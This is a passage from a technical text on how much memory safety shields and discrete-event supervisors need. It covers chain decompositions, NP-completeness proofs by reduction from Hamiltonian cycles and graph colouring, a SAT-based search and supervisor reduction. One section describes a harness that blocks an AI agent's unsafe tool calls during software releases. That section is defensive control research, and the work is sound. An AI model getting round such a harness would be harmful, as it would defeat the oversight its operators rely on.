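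A plant-specific memory can do this with two states. On the way to *P* it stores whether the route began with *a* or *b*, and on the way to *R* it uses the same two values to store whether the route ends with *c* or *d*. A chromatic memory has to treat a *c* the same way on both kinds of route, even though a *c* must not overwrite the stored value on the way to *P* and must be recorded on the way to *R*.

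This difference also appears in how the residuals split into chains. By Dilworth's theorem, the size of the largest antichain equals the smallest number of chains that cover all residuals. For the four-event rule, the two chains {Init, A, AB, C} and {B, D} cover them. However, the event *b* maps the first chain to {B, AB, C}, which is not contained in either chain. Bouyer and colleagues point out that a chromatic memory needs every event to map each chain into a chain in the cover, while a plant-specific memory does not.

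A memory with fewer states can need a larger update table. Vandenhove (2023), in *Strategy Complexity of Zero-Sum Games on Graphs*, observes that the table of a chromatic memory has one entry for each pair of memory state and event, while a plant-specific table has one for each pair of memory state and transition. The three-state chromatic memory therefore needs 12 entries in every plant, but a two-state plant-specific memory needs 2,000 in a plant with 1,000 transitions. Randour (2025), in *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder*, warns more generally that results on strategy complexity can change considerably with the memory model.

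Other rules have much larger gaps than the one between two and three. Casares and Ohlmann (2025), in *The memory of ω-regular and BC(Σ₂⁰) objectives*, note that the two kinds of memory can differ exponentially in size. In one family of rules that Vandenhove describes, two plant-specific states are always enough, but the required number of chromatic states grows without limit. These rules concern which events occur infinitely often, so they are not safety rules. For a single finite plant with |*V*| states, Vandenhove cites an upper bound of (*n* + 1)^|*V*| on the number of chromatic states needed when a plant-specific memory with *n* states works.

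### One strategy for every starting state

The chromatic theorem requires a single strategy that stays safe from every starting state where this is possible, with the memory in its initial state each time. This requirement is natural for a learning agent that trains in many short episodes with different starting states. The proof of necessity relies on this requirement because the plant in the proof has two starting states.

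Vandenhove examines how much memory this requirement for a single strategy adds, using the rule that *a* and *b* must not both occur. One starting state leads to *p* with an *a*, another leads there with a *b*, and at *p* the agent chooses between *a* forever and *b* forever. A strategy without memory works for either starting state alone, but a single strategy for both needs two memory states. If the opponent instead chooses whether *p* is reached with an *a* or a *b*, the agent needs two memory states even from one starting state, so requiring a single strategy adds no memory.

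Letting the opponent choose works unless one of the two histories is empty, since the opponent cannot produce an empty sequence of events. If a non-empty history has the same residual as the empty one, it can be used instead. In the four-event rule, a single *c* has the same residual as the empty history, so the rule meets this requirement.

For the rule that a run must not begin with *b* followed by *a*, the memory needed depends on whether one strategy must work from every starting state. Suppose *p* has one exit that produces *a* forever and another that produces one *b* and then *a* forever. An agent that starts at *p* must take the first exit, but an agent that starts at a state that produces *b* and leads to *p* must take the second. A single strategy for both starting states therefore needs two memory states, although Vandenhove shows that for each starting state in any plant some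 memoryless strategy works. The lower bound in the antichain theorem has the same exception, because the opponent in its plant also has to produce the histories.

### From the strategy to a shield

The strategy in the proof picks one action at each step, while a shield should leave the agent as much choice as it can. In the language of games, such a shield is what Neider and colleagues call a multi-strategy, which assigns a set of moves to each history. A compact shield follows from the proof in these steps:

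1. Solve the safety game on pairs of plant states and automaton states, as for the water tank, to find the winnable pairs.
2. For each plant state *v* and memory state *m*, find the smallest residual in Γₘ that is winnable from *v*.
3. Allow every action that is safe for this residual, meaning that the next pair is winnable whatever the opponent does.

This shield is safe by the same induction as before, which holds for any choice among the allowed actions. At least one action is always available where safety can be guaranteed, because a winnable pair has a safe action. The shield also protects some runs that the theorem doesn't cover. If a run starts where the opponent could force a violation, but the opponent then makes a mistake, the true residual may become winnable. That residual is still in Γₘ, so the shield protects the run from that point on.

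At runtime, the four-event shield stores one of three values instead of six, and its table of allowed actions has half as many rows. The algorithm that computes the table still has to solve the game with all the automaton states.

### What the compact shield blocks

One example is a plant with a single state in which the agent can always choose any of the four events. All six non-empty residuals are winnable because the agent can, for instance, keep repeating *a* once it has seen both *a* and *b*. In *m*₁, A has the smallest residual, and the shield allows all four events. In *m*₂, D has the smallest residual, so the shield blocks *c*.

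As a result, the agent can never produce *c* after its first *b*. In the illustration, an agent that has opened only the second file can no longer write to the first recipient, although the message would be harmless because the agent hasn't opened the other file. Even after it has opened both, writing to the first recipient would be acceptable as long as it has not written to the second since then. The most permissive shield allows the message in both situations. The memory also never reaches *m*₃ in this plant, since it can only get there through a *c* in *m*₂. The third memory state is necessary for other plants, such as the one with *P* and *R*, where the opponent can produce *c*.

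Counting event sequences gives a rough measure of the loss. Over *n* steps, the compact shield allows 3ⁿ + *n* · 3ⁿ⁻¹ sequences. The first term is the number of sequences without *b*. The second is the number with at least one *b*, since the first *b* can occur at any of the *n* steps and every other step has three choices. For ten steps, the compact shield allows 255,879 sequences, the most permissive shield allows 566,484, and a memoryless shield that always blocks *c* allows 59,049.

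Other three-state memories block different harmless actions. For example, exchanging the roles of *a* and *b* gives a memory that also suffices, because the rule treats the two alike. In the one-state plant, its shield blocks *c* after the first *a* and allows it after a *b*. Neither shield is more permissive than the other, so a designer must choose which harmless behaviour to give up. This freedom makes the smallest safe memory hard to find.

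The valve rule also has a compact shield. Its residuals "Two owed", "One owed" and "Free" form a chain, and "Closed" is incomparable with the first two. A chromatic memory with two states is enough, since it only has to record whether the last event was "close". In the water tank, this shield allows the valve to open at up to 93 litres, as the most permissive shield does, but it doesn't record how long the valve has been open. Up to 95 litres it acts as if two more seconds were owed, and at 96 and 97 litres as if one were. In both cases it blocks "close", even after the valve has been open for three seconds. At 98 litres "Free" becomes the smallest winnable residual, and the shield forces the valve to close.

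The following table compares how many memory states several rules need in the worst plant. The rule in the second row keeps a counter between 0 and *N*. Events can raise the counter by one, leave it unchanged or reset it to zero. Colcombet and colleagues show that the rule's residuals form a chain, because a continuation that is acceptable from a high value is also acceptable from a lower one.

| Rule | Safe, plant-specific | Safe, chromatic | Most permissive |
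|---|---|---|---|
| No sending after reading | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Counter never exceeds *N* | 1 | 1 | *N* + 1 |
| Not both *a* and *b* | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Valve open for three seconds | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Four-event rule | 2 | 3 | 6 |

The counter shows how much more memory the most permissive shield can need than a safe one. A safe shield can enforce a limit of 1,000 without counting, by acting at each plant state as if the counter had the highest value from which the agent can still stay safe. The most permissive shield needs 1,001 memory states to enforce the same limit.

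Finkbeiner, Metzger and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of Universal Safety Controllers*, choose the larger memory to reuse one controller in different plants without giving up harmless behaviour. Their universal controller keeps every state of the rule's automaton. For each combination of automaton state and controller output, it includes a condition describing the plants in which that output is safe. An algorithm then checks these conditions against a particular plant and derives a controller for it. They prove that, in every plant where some controller can enforce the rule, the universal controller permits exactly the controllers that do so. For the four-event rule, it would keep all six non-empty residuals. The compact shield's three memory states could not support the same guarantee.

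## Why the smallest safe memory is hard to find: a reduction from Hamiltonian cycles

A short argument showed that the four-event rule needs three chromatic memory states. For larger rules, a computer has to search for the smallest memory, and Bouyer and colleagues prove that the underlying decision problem is NP-complete.

- **Input:** a deterministic finite automaton that recognises the forbidden event sequences, and a number *k*.
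- **Question:** is there a chromatic memory with at most *k* states that suffices in every plant?

As before, a memory suffices if a single strategy based on it is safe from every starting state where safety can be guaranteed. The input contains no plant. A later section covers the separate problem of finding the smallest memory for one given plant. The question is only interesting when *k* is smaller than the number of automaton states, because the automaton itself is always a sufficient memory.

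### Covering the automaton with chains

The test for a sufficient memory is that the residuals that can occur together with any one memory state form a chain. This test applies to a memory that somebody has already proposed. To search for one, Bouyer and colleagues restate the condition in terms of the automaton alone. A monotone decomposition is a list of sets Γ₁, …, Γₖ of automaton states with these properties:

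- **Cover:** every automaton state belongs to at least one set.
- **Closure:** for every set Γᵢ and every event *c*, some set Γⱼ contains all the states to which *c* leads from Γᵢ.
- **Chain:** the residuals of the states in each set form a chain.

The sets may overlap. For the four-event rule, the sets {Init, A}, {B, AB, D, violation} and {B, AB, C, violation} form a monotone decomposition in which B, AB and violation each appear twice. For example, the event *c* leads from the second set to B, C and violation, which are all in the third.

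An automaton has a monotone decomposition with *k* sets if and only if some chromatic memory with *k* states suffices. Given such a memory, let Γₘ be the set of automaton states that can occur together with memory state *m*. Every reachable automaton state occurs with some memory state, so these sets cover the automaton. If an automaton state occurs with *m*, then after an event *c* its successor occurs with the successor of *m*, so the closure property holds. Each Γₘ is also a chain, because that is the condition for the memory to suffice.

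In the other direction, each set of the decomposition becomes a memory state. The memory starts in any set that contains the automaton's initial state. For each set and event, the designer chooses the next memory state from the sets that closure allows. By induction, the automaton's state is always in the current set. Two histories that lead to the same memory state therefore lead to automaton states in the same chain, so their residuals are comparable and the memory suffices.

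The problem is in NP because a computer can check a proposed decomposition in polynomial time. For an automaton with *N* states and *k* < *N*, the proposal lists fewer than *N* sets of at most *N* states each. The computer checks cover and closure by going through the sets, states and events. To check the chain property, it first finds which residuals contain which others by running the automaton from two states *q* and *q*′ at once. The residual of *q* is not contained in that of *q*′ exactly when some event sequence takes *q*′ to the violation state while *q* still has an acceptable continuation. There are only *N*² pairs of states to explore.

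### Turning a graph into a rule

A Hamiltonian cycle in a directed graph is a route along the edges that visits every vertex exactly once and returns to its start. Deciding whether a graph has one is an NP-complete problem. Bouyer and colleagues give a polynomial-time procedure that turns any graph *G* into an automaton and a number *k*, such that *G* has a Hamiltonian cycle if and only if the automaton has a monotone decomposition with *k* sets. A fast algorithm for finding the smallest memory would therefore give a fast algorithm for deciding whether a graph has a Hamiltonian cycle.

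Let *G* have *n* vertices and *m* edges, with *m* ≥ *n*, since a graph with fewer edges cannot have a Hamiltonian cycle. The construction places a second graph, the template, next to *G*. Its vertices 1′, 2′, …, *n*′ form a single cycle with edges 1′→2′, 2′→3′ and so on up to *n*′→1′. A Hamiltonian cycle in *G* pairs the template's vertices one-to-one with those of *G* so that every template edge corresponds to an edge of *G*.

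The automaton has one state for each item, meaning each vertex or edge of either graph, and three other states called Start, Safe and violation. Its events are "in", "out" and one naming event *a*(*z*) for each item *z*.

| State | After "in" | After "out" | After *a*(*z*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Start | Start | *z* |
| a vertex *v* | *v* | *v* | violation or Safe |
| an edge *v*→*w* | *v* | *w* | violation or Safe |
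| Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| violation | violation | violation | violation |

The first naming event in a run selects an item. If the item is an edge, "in" replaces it by the vertex where it begins and "out" by the vertex where it ends. The next naming event is a test that decides the run for good. If the current item is *y*, the event *a*(*z*) leads to the violation state in three cases, and to Safe in all others:

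- *z* is *y* itself;
- *y* is a vertex of *G* and *z* is a template vertex;
- *y* is an edge of *G* and *z* is a template edge.

The naming events serve only to put the residuals in the right order. Only *a*(1′) fails the test from the template vertex 1′. From a vertex of *G*, the naming events of that vertex and of all template vertices fail. The residual of every vertex of *G* therefore lies strictly inside the residual of every template vertex, and the same holds for edges. Any other two items are incomparable, because each has a naming event that fails from it but not from the other.

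Start is incomparable with every item *y*. The event *a*(*y*) followed by "in" forever is acceptable from Start but not from *y*. If *a*(*z*) passes the test from *y*, then repeating *a*(*z*) forever is acceptable from *y* but not from Start, where the first *a*(*z*) selects *z* and the second fails. Safe has the largest residual and the violation state has the empty one, so both can join any chain.

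The *n* vertices of *G*, its *m* edges and Start thus form an antichain. A monotone decomposition must put each of them in a different set, so it needs at least *n* + *m* + 1 sets. The construction sets *k* = *n* + *m* + 1, so the problem is to decide whether this many sets are enough.

### A graph with a Hamiltonian cycle

Let *G* have the vertices 1, 2 and 3 and the edges 1→2, 2→3, 3→1 and 1→3. *G* has seven items and the template has six, so the automaton has 13 + 3 = 16 states and 13 + 2 = 15 events. The number of sets is *k* = 3 + 4 + 1 = 8.

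The Hamiltonian cycle 1→2→3→1 shows how to pair the template with *G*. The following eight sets, each with Safe and violation added, form a monotone decomposition.

| Set | Other states in it | "in" leads into | "out" leads into |
|---|---|---|---|
| Γ₁ | 1′, 1 | Γ₁ | Γ₁ |
| Γ₂ | 2′, 2 | Γ₂ | Γ₂ |
| Γ₃ | 3′, 3 | Γ₃ | Γ₃ |
| Γ₄ | 1′→2′, 1→2 | Γ₁ | Γ₂ |
| Γ₅ | 2′→3′, 2→3 | Γ₂ | Γ₃ |
| Γ₆ | 3′→1′, 3→1 | Γ₃ | Γ₁ |
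| Γ₇ | 1→3 | Γ₁ | Γ₃ |
| Γ₈ | Start | Γ₈ | Γ₈ |

The sets cover all 16 states, and each is a chain. The table shows closure for "in" and "out". From any of the first seven sets, a naming event leads only to Safe and violation, which every set contains. From Γ₈, the event *a*(*z*) leads to *z*, Safe and violation, which are all in the set that contains *z*.

The same method works for any graph with a Hamiltonian cycle *u*₁, …, *u*ₙ. Each template vertex *i*′ shares a set with *u*ᵢ, and each template edge shares a set with the corresponding edge of the cycle. Each of the *m* − *n* edges outside the cycle gets its own set, and so does Start. This makes *n* + *n* + (*m* − *n*) + 1 = *n* + *m* + 1 sets.

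### From a small decomposition back to a cycle

For the converse, suppose some monotone decomposition has only *n* + *m* + 1 sets. The antichain also has *n* + *m* + 1 states, so each set contains exactly one of them, which is a vertex of *G*, an edge of *G* or Start.

A template vertex is comparable only with the vertices of *G*, Safe and violation, so it must lie in one of the *n* sets that contain a vertex of *G*. No two template vertices are comparable, so no two can share a set. Each template vertex *i*′ therefore lies in exactly one set, together with exactly one vertex of *G*, which we call *u*ᵢ. The vertices *u*₁, …, *u*ₙ are all different, so they list every vertex of *G* once.

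We still need to show that *G* has an edge from each *u*ᵢ to the next. By the same reasoning as before, the template edge from *i*′ to the next template vertex shares a set with some edge *v*→*w* of *G*. The event "in" leads from this set to *i*′ and *v*, among other states, so closure requires a set that contains both. The only set containing *i*′ has *u*ᵢ as its only vertex of *G*, so *v* = *u*ᵢ. The same argument for the event "out" shows that *w* is the vertex paired with the next template vertex. Hence *G* has an edge from *u*ᵢ to *u*ᵢ₊₁ for every *i* < *n*, and from *u*ₙ back to *u*₁, so the list is a Hamiltonian cycle.

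If we replace the edge 3→1 by 3→2, no edge of *G* ends at vertex 1, so there is no Hamiltonian cycle. The automaton still has 16 states and 15 events, and *k* is still 8. In a decomposition with eight sets, one template vertex would have to share a set with vertex 1. The template looks the same from each of its vertices, so we can assume that this vertex is 1′. The template edge 3′→1′ shares a set with some edge of *G*, and "out" leads from that set to 1′ and to the end of the *G* edge. Closure then forces the *G* edge to end at vertex 1, but none of the four edges does.

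The table above shows what goes wrong when 3→2 replaces 3→1. "Out" then leads from Γ₆ to 1′ and 2, which are comparable, so the memory could treat them alike, but none of the eight sets contains both. Adding 2 to Γ₁ would put it together with 1, and adding 1′ to Γ₂ would put it together with 2′, but both pairs are incomparable. A ninth set containing 1′, 2, Safe and violation solves the problem, since "in" and "out" leave it unchanged. The smallest memory for the changed graph therefore has nine states.

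### Why covering with chains alone is easy

Both graphs have three vertices and four edges, and the order of the residuals depends only on these two numbers. Replacing 3→1 by 3→2 changes only where "out" leads from a single state. Of the three conditions on a decomposition, only closure depends on these transitions. Without closure, eight sets would be enough for either graph, and any of the six ways to pair 1′, 2′ and 3′ with 1, 2 and 3 would work. A graph with 20 vertices has 20! pairings, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, and only those that trace a Hamiltonian cycle satisfy closure.

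Without closure, the task is to cover an ordered set with as few chains as possible. By Dilworth's theorem, the answer is the size of the largest antichain, which Colcombet and colleagues showed to be the number of memory states for a plant-specific update rule. A standard method finds the chains by matching:

1. Minimise the automaton, so that different states have different residuals.
2. Write down every state twice, once on the left and once on the right.
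3. Draw a line from *q* on the left to *q*′ on the right whenever the residual of *q* lies strictly inside that of *q*′.
4. Choose as many lines as possible so that no two of them share an endpoint.

Each chosen line makes *q*′ the next state after *q* in a chain. Every state starts as its own chain, and each line joins two chains into one, so *M* lines leave *N* − *M* chains. In the example, the largest matching has eight lines and leaves 16 − 8 = 8 chains. *A linear-time parameterized algorithm for computing the width of a DAG* (2020) bounds this method's running time by a constant multiple of √*N* times the number of comparable pairs. *Minimum Chain Cover in Almost Linear Time* (2023) presents a randomised algorithm whose running time is, with high probability, slightly more than proportional to the number of edges in a graph that represents the order.

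Dropping the chain condition also makes the problem trivial, since a single set with all the automaton's states satisfies cover and closure. The problem is hard because the sets must be chains and also satisfy closure. Chains that seem suitable at first may lead, a few events later, to a set of states that no single chain in the cover contains.

In the automata built by the reduction, the largest antichain always has *n* + *m* + 1 states, so a plant-specific memory of that size always suffices. A computer can find this size quickly, but deciding whether a chromatic memory can be equally small is still NP-complete.

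*Characterising memory in infinite games* (2022) also lists as known results that, for safety rules, the plant-specific memory equals the size of the largest antichain, while the chromatic problem is NP-complete. The contrast is similar for Muller conditions, which specify the events that occur infinitely often. According to Bouyer and colleagues, the plant-specific memory for a Muller condition can be computed in polynomial time from a tree that represents the condition, but the chromatic problem is NP-complete. Casares and Ohlmann prove that the chromatic problem stays in NP for every ω-regular rule, meaning every rule on infinite sequences that a finite automaton can express, if the input is a deterministic parity automaton. The problem is already NP-complete for safety rules, which are among the simplest ω-regular rules.

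### What the result means for a designer

Because the problem is NP-complete, no algorithm finds the smallest memory in polynomial time for every automaton unless P = NP. The automata in the proof encode a graph problem and have almost as many events as states, so the proof alone does not establish hardness for rules with few events. This worst-case result also does not predict how long the search takes for a practical rule, such as one written for a valve or a file.

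The search also takes place before the run, so its difficulty does not slow the shield down. It needs to happen only once for each rule, because the resulting memory works in every plant. A smaller memory mainly helps the designer by shrinking the table of allowed actions, which has a row for each pair of plant state and memory state. For the first example graph, a safe shield needs eight memory states and the most permissive one needs 15. Using eight cuts the table almost in half, though it reduces the storage for the current memory state only from four bits to three.

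A designer can also accept a small memory that may not be the smallest. Checking that it suffices takes polynomial time. The size of the smallest memory lies between the size of the largest antichain and the number of non-empty residuals, both easy to compute, and these bounds limit how far the chosen memory can be from the best. If a quick method finds a decomposition as small as the largest antichain, no further search is necessary.

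The reduction also does not exclude an efficient algorithm that always comes within 50% of the smallest memory. For any graph in the reduction, a designer can pair the template vertices with the vertices of *G* arbitrarily and give each edge of both graphs its own set. Together with the set for Start, this makes 2*n* + *m* + 1 sets, which is less than 50% above the minimum because *m* ≥ *n*.

However, the hardness result is in terms of the automaton's size. If a designer starts from a temporal-logic formula, the automaton may be doubly exponential in the formula's length. Even a fast algorithm for finding the smallest memory would then have to read an enormous input.

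### Searching with a SAT solver

Bouyer and colleagues wrote a Python program that takes an automaton or a regular expression and finds a smallest memory with a SAT solver, a tool that decides whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula. As Vandenhove describes it, the program runs a binary search on *k*, which is possible because a memory with *k* + 1 states suffices whenever one with *k* states does. For each *k* it tries, it builds a formula with a variable *x*(*q*, *i*) for every automaton state *q* and every set Γᵢ. The variable is true if *q* belongs to Γᵢ. The formula expresses the three conditions as follows.

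- **Cover:** for every *q*, at least one of *x*(*q*, 1), …, *x*(*q*, *k*) is true.
- **Closure:** for every *i* and every event *c*, there is a *j* such that, for every *q*, if *x*(*q*, *i*) is true then so is *x*(*q*′, *j*), where *q*′ is the state to which *c* leads from *q*.
- **Chain:** for every *i* and every two incomparable states *q* and *q*′, *x*(*q*, *i*) and *x*(*q*′, *i*) are not both true.

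If the solver finds a satisfying assignment, the program reads the sets from it and turns them into a memory. If the solver proves there is none, *k* states are not enough. The final memory is therefore guaranteed to be as small as possible.

SAT solvers usually require a list of clauses, each of which says that at least one of several literals is true. The closure condition does not have this form, and translating it adds auxiliary variables. For an automaton with *N* states and |*C*| events, the result has

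*kN* + *k*²(*N* + 1)|*C*|

variables, and the number of clauses grows at most in proportion to *kN*² + *k*²*N*|*C*|. Most clauses contain only two or three literals. For the four-event rule, the formula has 142 variables for *k* = 2, where it is unsatisfiable, and 309 for *k* = 3. The 16-state automaton from the example graph already needs 16,448 variables for *k* = 8, mainly because the number of variables grows with the square of *k*.

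Vandenhove demonstrates the program on a longer version of the four-event rule, in which a run violates the rule if it contains both *a* and *b*, then both *c* and *d*, and then both *e* and *f*. The automaton has ten states, and the program finds that the smallest chromatic memory has five, which Vandenhove calls not obvious. A plant-specific memory needs only two states because no three residuals are pairwise incomparable. The most permissive shield needs nine.

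The sets in the program's output show what the extra memory states record. Four of the five sets each contain one of the two states in which the run has completed half of the pair *c*, *d*, and one of the two in which it has completed half of the pair *e*, *f*, and all four combinations occur. The update rule of a chromatic memory cannot depend on which pair will matter in the plant, so the memory has to keep track of both. The fifth set contains the initial state and one of the two states for the pair *a*, *b*. It also contains two states that never occur together with the corresponding memory state, which the conditions on a decomposition allow.

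Vandenhove reports the sizes of the formulas but no running times, so it remains unclear how large an automaton the program can handle.

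## One known plant: reducing a supervisor without changing what it allows

A memory that has to work in every plant must handle event sequences that a particular plant never produces. A designer who knows the plant can ignore those sequences and merge memory states that need to be separate only because of them. Engineers have studied this problem since the 1980s in supervisory control, a theory that Ramadge and Wonham founded for systems that change state in discrete steps, such as production lines.

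### Supervisors as shields

In supervisory control, every event in the plant is either controllable or uncontrollable. A supervisor reads the events of a run and may disable controllable events after each step. It cannot disable an uncontrollable event or force any event to happen.

*Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (Gu and Zhu, 2026) applies the theory to a language-model agent that releases software. The agent's tool calls are controllable because a program between the agent and its tools can refuse them. Incidents and the completion of a rollout that the agent has started are uncontrollable. The rule is that no release may go live while an incident has frozen releases.

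Their algorithm computes the supervisor with the same backward search used for the water tank, treating uncontrollable events as the opponent's moves. In one version of the plant, a rollout goes live by itself once started. An incident may occur before it goes live, so the algorithm removes every state with a rollout under way, and no safe supervisor can let the agent deploy anything. Gu and Zhu then add a separate "publish" step that the supervisor can refuse. The algorithm keeps 30 of the new plant's 32 states, and the agent can deploy.

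Gu and Zhu show that no safe supervisor allows an event that the computed one disables. The computed supervisor is therefore the most permissive shield if waiting counts as an action. Supervisors usually must also be nonblocking, meaning the agent can always still finish its run. This requirement can make a supervisor stricter, but it changes nothing in the plant with the "publish" step.

Researchers measure a supervisor's size differently from a shield's memory. In the classical theory, a supervisor sees only events, not the plant state, so its own states must also hold whatever it needs to know about the plant. The standard construction tracks both the plant and the specification. *Localization of DES Supervisory Control with Event Reduction* (Saeidi, Afzalian and Gharavian, 2017) bounds the supervisor's size by the number of plant states times the number of specification states.

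Much of this information can be redundant, since the plant already limits which events can occur. Supervisor reduction searches for a smaller supervisor that is control equivalent to the original, meaning the plant has the same runs under both. Unlike the compact shields for the four-event rule, the smaller supervisor leaves the agent as free as the original did.

### Three results on the smallest supervisor

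Vaz and Wonham published the first journal paper on supervisor reduction in 1986. Their algorithm takes exponential time. Tsitsiklis (1987), in *On the Control of Discrete-Event Dynamical Systems*, proved that the underlying decision problem is NP-complete. Su and Wonham (2004), in *Supervisor Reduction for Discrete-Event Systems*, also proved that finding a smallest supervisor is NP-hard, and gave a polynomial-time algorithm that can shrink a supervisor considerably but does not always find the smallest one.

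Tsitsiklis separates the design of a supervisor from its reduction. Computing a most permissive supervisor takes polynomial time when the supervisor observes every event. The difficulty begins when the designer also wants as few states as possible. It is already present for supervisors whose decisions depend only on the current plant state, which is the case that Tsitsiklis considers:

- **Input:** a plant, a supervisor that decides from the current plant state, and a number *L*.
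- **Question:** is there a control-equivalent supervisor with at most *L* states?

If *L* is at least the number of plant states, the answer is always yes, because the supervisor can keep a copy of the plant. Otherwise, a computer can check a proposed supervisor in polynomial time by testing whether the plant has the same runs under it as under the original supervisor, so the problem is in NP.

### The reduction from graph colouring

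A *K*-colouring of an undirected graph gives each vertex one of *K* colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. Deciding whether a graph has one is NP-complete. Let the graph have *n* vertices, each with at least one edge. Tsitsiklis builds a plant with two states, *i* and *i*′, for each vertex *i*. The plant starts in state 1 and has two kinds of event:

- The event "go *i*" is possible in every state and leads to *i*.
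- The event for an edge between *i* and *j* is possible only in the states *i* and *j*. It leads from *i* to *i*′ and from *j* to *j*′.

The given supervisor disables "go *i*" in state *i*′ and nothing else, so a run that has just left a vertex by an edge event cannot return to it immediately. The bound on the number of supervisor states is *L* = *K* + *n*.

Suppose the graph has a *K*-colouring. The new supervisor has *K* + *n* states, one for each colour and one for each *i*′. After "go *i*", it enters the state for the colour of *i*. If an edge event follows, its colour state identifies which end of the edge the plant was in, because the two ends have different colours. The supervisor then enters the matching state *i*′, where it disables "go *i*". It therefore makes the same decisions as the original.

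For the other direction, suppose some control-equivalent supervisor has at most *K* + *n* states. When the plant is in *i*′, the supervisor must disable "go *i*" and allow all other "go" events, so it needs a different state for each *i*. This takes at least *n* states, so at most *K* remain in which the supervisor disables no "go" event. Let the colour of vertex *i* be the state that the supervisor enters when "go *i*" is the first event of the run. This state is one of those remaining, because the supervisor must not disable anything when the plant is in *i*.

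To see that this is a colouring, suppose that two neighbours *i* and *j* had the same colour. The supervisor would be in the same state after "go *i*" as after "go *j*", and the event for the edge between them would take it to the same state in both cases. But the plant would be in *i*′ in one case and *j*′ in the other, where the supervisor must disable different events, which it cannot do from one state. Neighbours therefore have different colours, and the graph has a *K*-colouring.

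### A cycle with four vertices

Let the graph be the cycle with edges 12, 23, 34 and 41. Two colours are enough, with red for vertices 1 and 3 and blue for 2 and 4. The plant has eight states, and the reduced supervisor has 2 + 4 = 6. The reduced supervisor starts in "Red".

| Supervisor state | Plant states | Disabled event | Next state after an edge event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1, 3 | none | 1′ after 12 or 41; 3′ after 23 or 34 |
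| Blue | 2, 4 | none | 2′ after 12 or 23; 4′ after 34 or 41 |
| 1′ | 1′ | go 1 | no edge event is possible |
| 2′ | 2′ | go 2 | no edge event is possible |
| 3′ | 3′ | go 3 | no edge event is possible |
| 4′ | 4′ | go 4 | no edge event is possible |

If the supervisor allows them, "go 1" and "go 3" lead to "Red" from every state, and "go 2" and "go 4" lead to "Blue". The state "Red" does not record whether the plant is in 1 or 3, but later events reveal this soon enough. The event 12 cannot occur in 3, so when it occurs, the plant must have been in 1.

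Five states would not be enough, because all four vertices would have to share one. If the graph also contains the diagonal between 1 and 3, it needs three colours and the supervisor needs seven states. With both diagonals, every vertex needs its own colour and the supervisor needs eight states.

Minimisation is fast for a most permissive shield that must work in every plant because equality of residuals is transitive. Compatibility in one plant is not. For example, without the edge 41, the cycle becomes the path 1–2–3–4, and a designer can merge 1 with 4, or 4 with 2, but not 1 with 2. The order of merging can also affect the number of states. A designer who starts by merging 1 with 4 must keep 2 and 3 separate, which gives seven states, while merging 1 with 3 and 2 with 4 gives six.

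### Control covers

Vaz and Wonham introduced the control cover to describe which merges are possible. Su and Wonham, in *A Generalized Theory on Supervisor Reduction*, extend it to supervisors that do not observe every event. For each supervisor state *z*, let En(*z*) be the set of events that the supervisor allows there, and let D(*z*) be the set of events that are possible in the plant but disabled by the supervisor. An event that cannot occur at *z* may be in neither set. A control cover is a list of non-empty sets of supervisor states with these properties:

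- **Cover:** every supervisor state belongs to at least one set.
- **Consistency:** for any two states *z* and *z*′ in the same set, no event is in both En(*z*) and D(*z*′), or in both En(*z*′) and D(*z*).
- **Closure:** for every set and every event, all the states to which this event leads from the set lie together in some set of the cover.

A further condition ensures that merged states agree on when a run counts as finished. Each set of merged states then becomes one state of a new supervisor, which Su and Wonham prove is control equivalent to the old one.

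The example is a water tank with a constant inflow and a valve at the outlet. A sensor reports whether the level is low, medium, high or extremely high, and the level must never become extremely high. The supervisor can prevent the valve from opening or closing. It reads the level but does not observe the valve's movements. The standard construction gives a supervisor with four states.

| State | Last reading | Allowed events | Disabled events |
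|---|---|---|---|
| *z*₀ | none yet | low, medium | none |
| *z*₁ | low | open, close, low, medium | none |
| *z*₂ | medium | open, close, low, medium, high | none |
| *z*₃ | high | open, medium, high | close |

The states conflict only over "close", which the supervisor allows in *z*₁ and *z*₂ and disables in *z*₃. The sets {*z*₀, *z*₁, *z*₂} and {*z*₃} form a control cover. They meet the closure condition because "high" leads to *z*₃, while "low" and "medium" lead to states in the first set. The reduced supervisor has two states, and its only function is to keep the valve from closing when the level is high.

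The state *z*₀ is consistent with all the others because the valve cannot move before the first reading. It could join *z*₃ instead, since {*z*₁, *z*₂} and {*z*₀, *z*₃} also form a control cover. The smallest supervisor for a plant is therefore not always unique, unlike the smallest memory for a most permissive shield in every plant.

Su and Wonham also prove that a search through control covers can find every possible reduction, except supervisors with superfluous transitions, if it starts from a particular supervisor computed from the plant and its permitted runs. A search that starts from another equivalent supervisor, such as one a designer has already partly merged by hand, may miss the smallest solution and can never find a smaller one than the search from the computed supervisor.

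Control covers resemble the monotone decompositions that describe a safe chromatic memory for every plant. Both require cover and closure, but in a monotone decomposition states may share a set only if their residuals are comparable, while in a control cover they may do so only if their decisions do not conflict in this plant.

Neither condition implies the other. For the read/send rule in its one-state plant, the residuals of "Clean" and "Read" form a chain, so a safe shield may treat both as "Read". A control cover cannot group them, because sending is allowed in one and disabled in the other. In the four-vertex cycle, the residuals after "go 1" and "go 3" are incomparable, because the continuation 12, "go 1" breaks the rule after "go 1" but not after "go 3", and the reverse holds for 12, "go 3". The supervisor can still merge states 1 and 3, because the plant never produces 12 in state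 3.

### Heuristics and the sizes they reach

The algorithm in Su and Wonham's 2004 paper runs in polynomial time and searches only for covers whose sets do not overlap, called control congruences. A second polynomial-time algorithm computes a lower bound on the size of the smallest supervisor. If the reduced supervisor's size equals this bound, the reduction is optimal, and Su and Wonham report that this happened in many instances. The NP-hardness is therefore less of an obstacle than the colouring construction might suggest.

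*An O(n²) Algorithm for Supervisor Reduction/Localization of Discrete-Event Systems* later made merging faster by keeping separate lists of state pairs that can and cannot be merged, so that it checks each pair at most once. Its running time is at most proportional to *n*² for a supervisor with *n* states. However, the algorithm may still not merge pairs in the best order, as the path 1–2–3–4 shows.

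Saeidi and colleagues report that reduction takes a supervisor for an industrial transfer line from 28 states and 65 transitions to 8 states and 31 transitions. They also study localisation, which splits a supervisor into one controller for each component of the plant. Each controller can disable only its own component's events, so two states conflict for that controller only if one disables such an event and the other allows it. More states can therefore be merged. Their method also lets each controller ignore some events, which reduces communication between the controllers.

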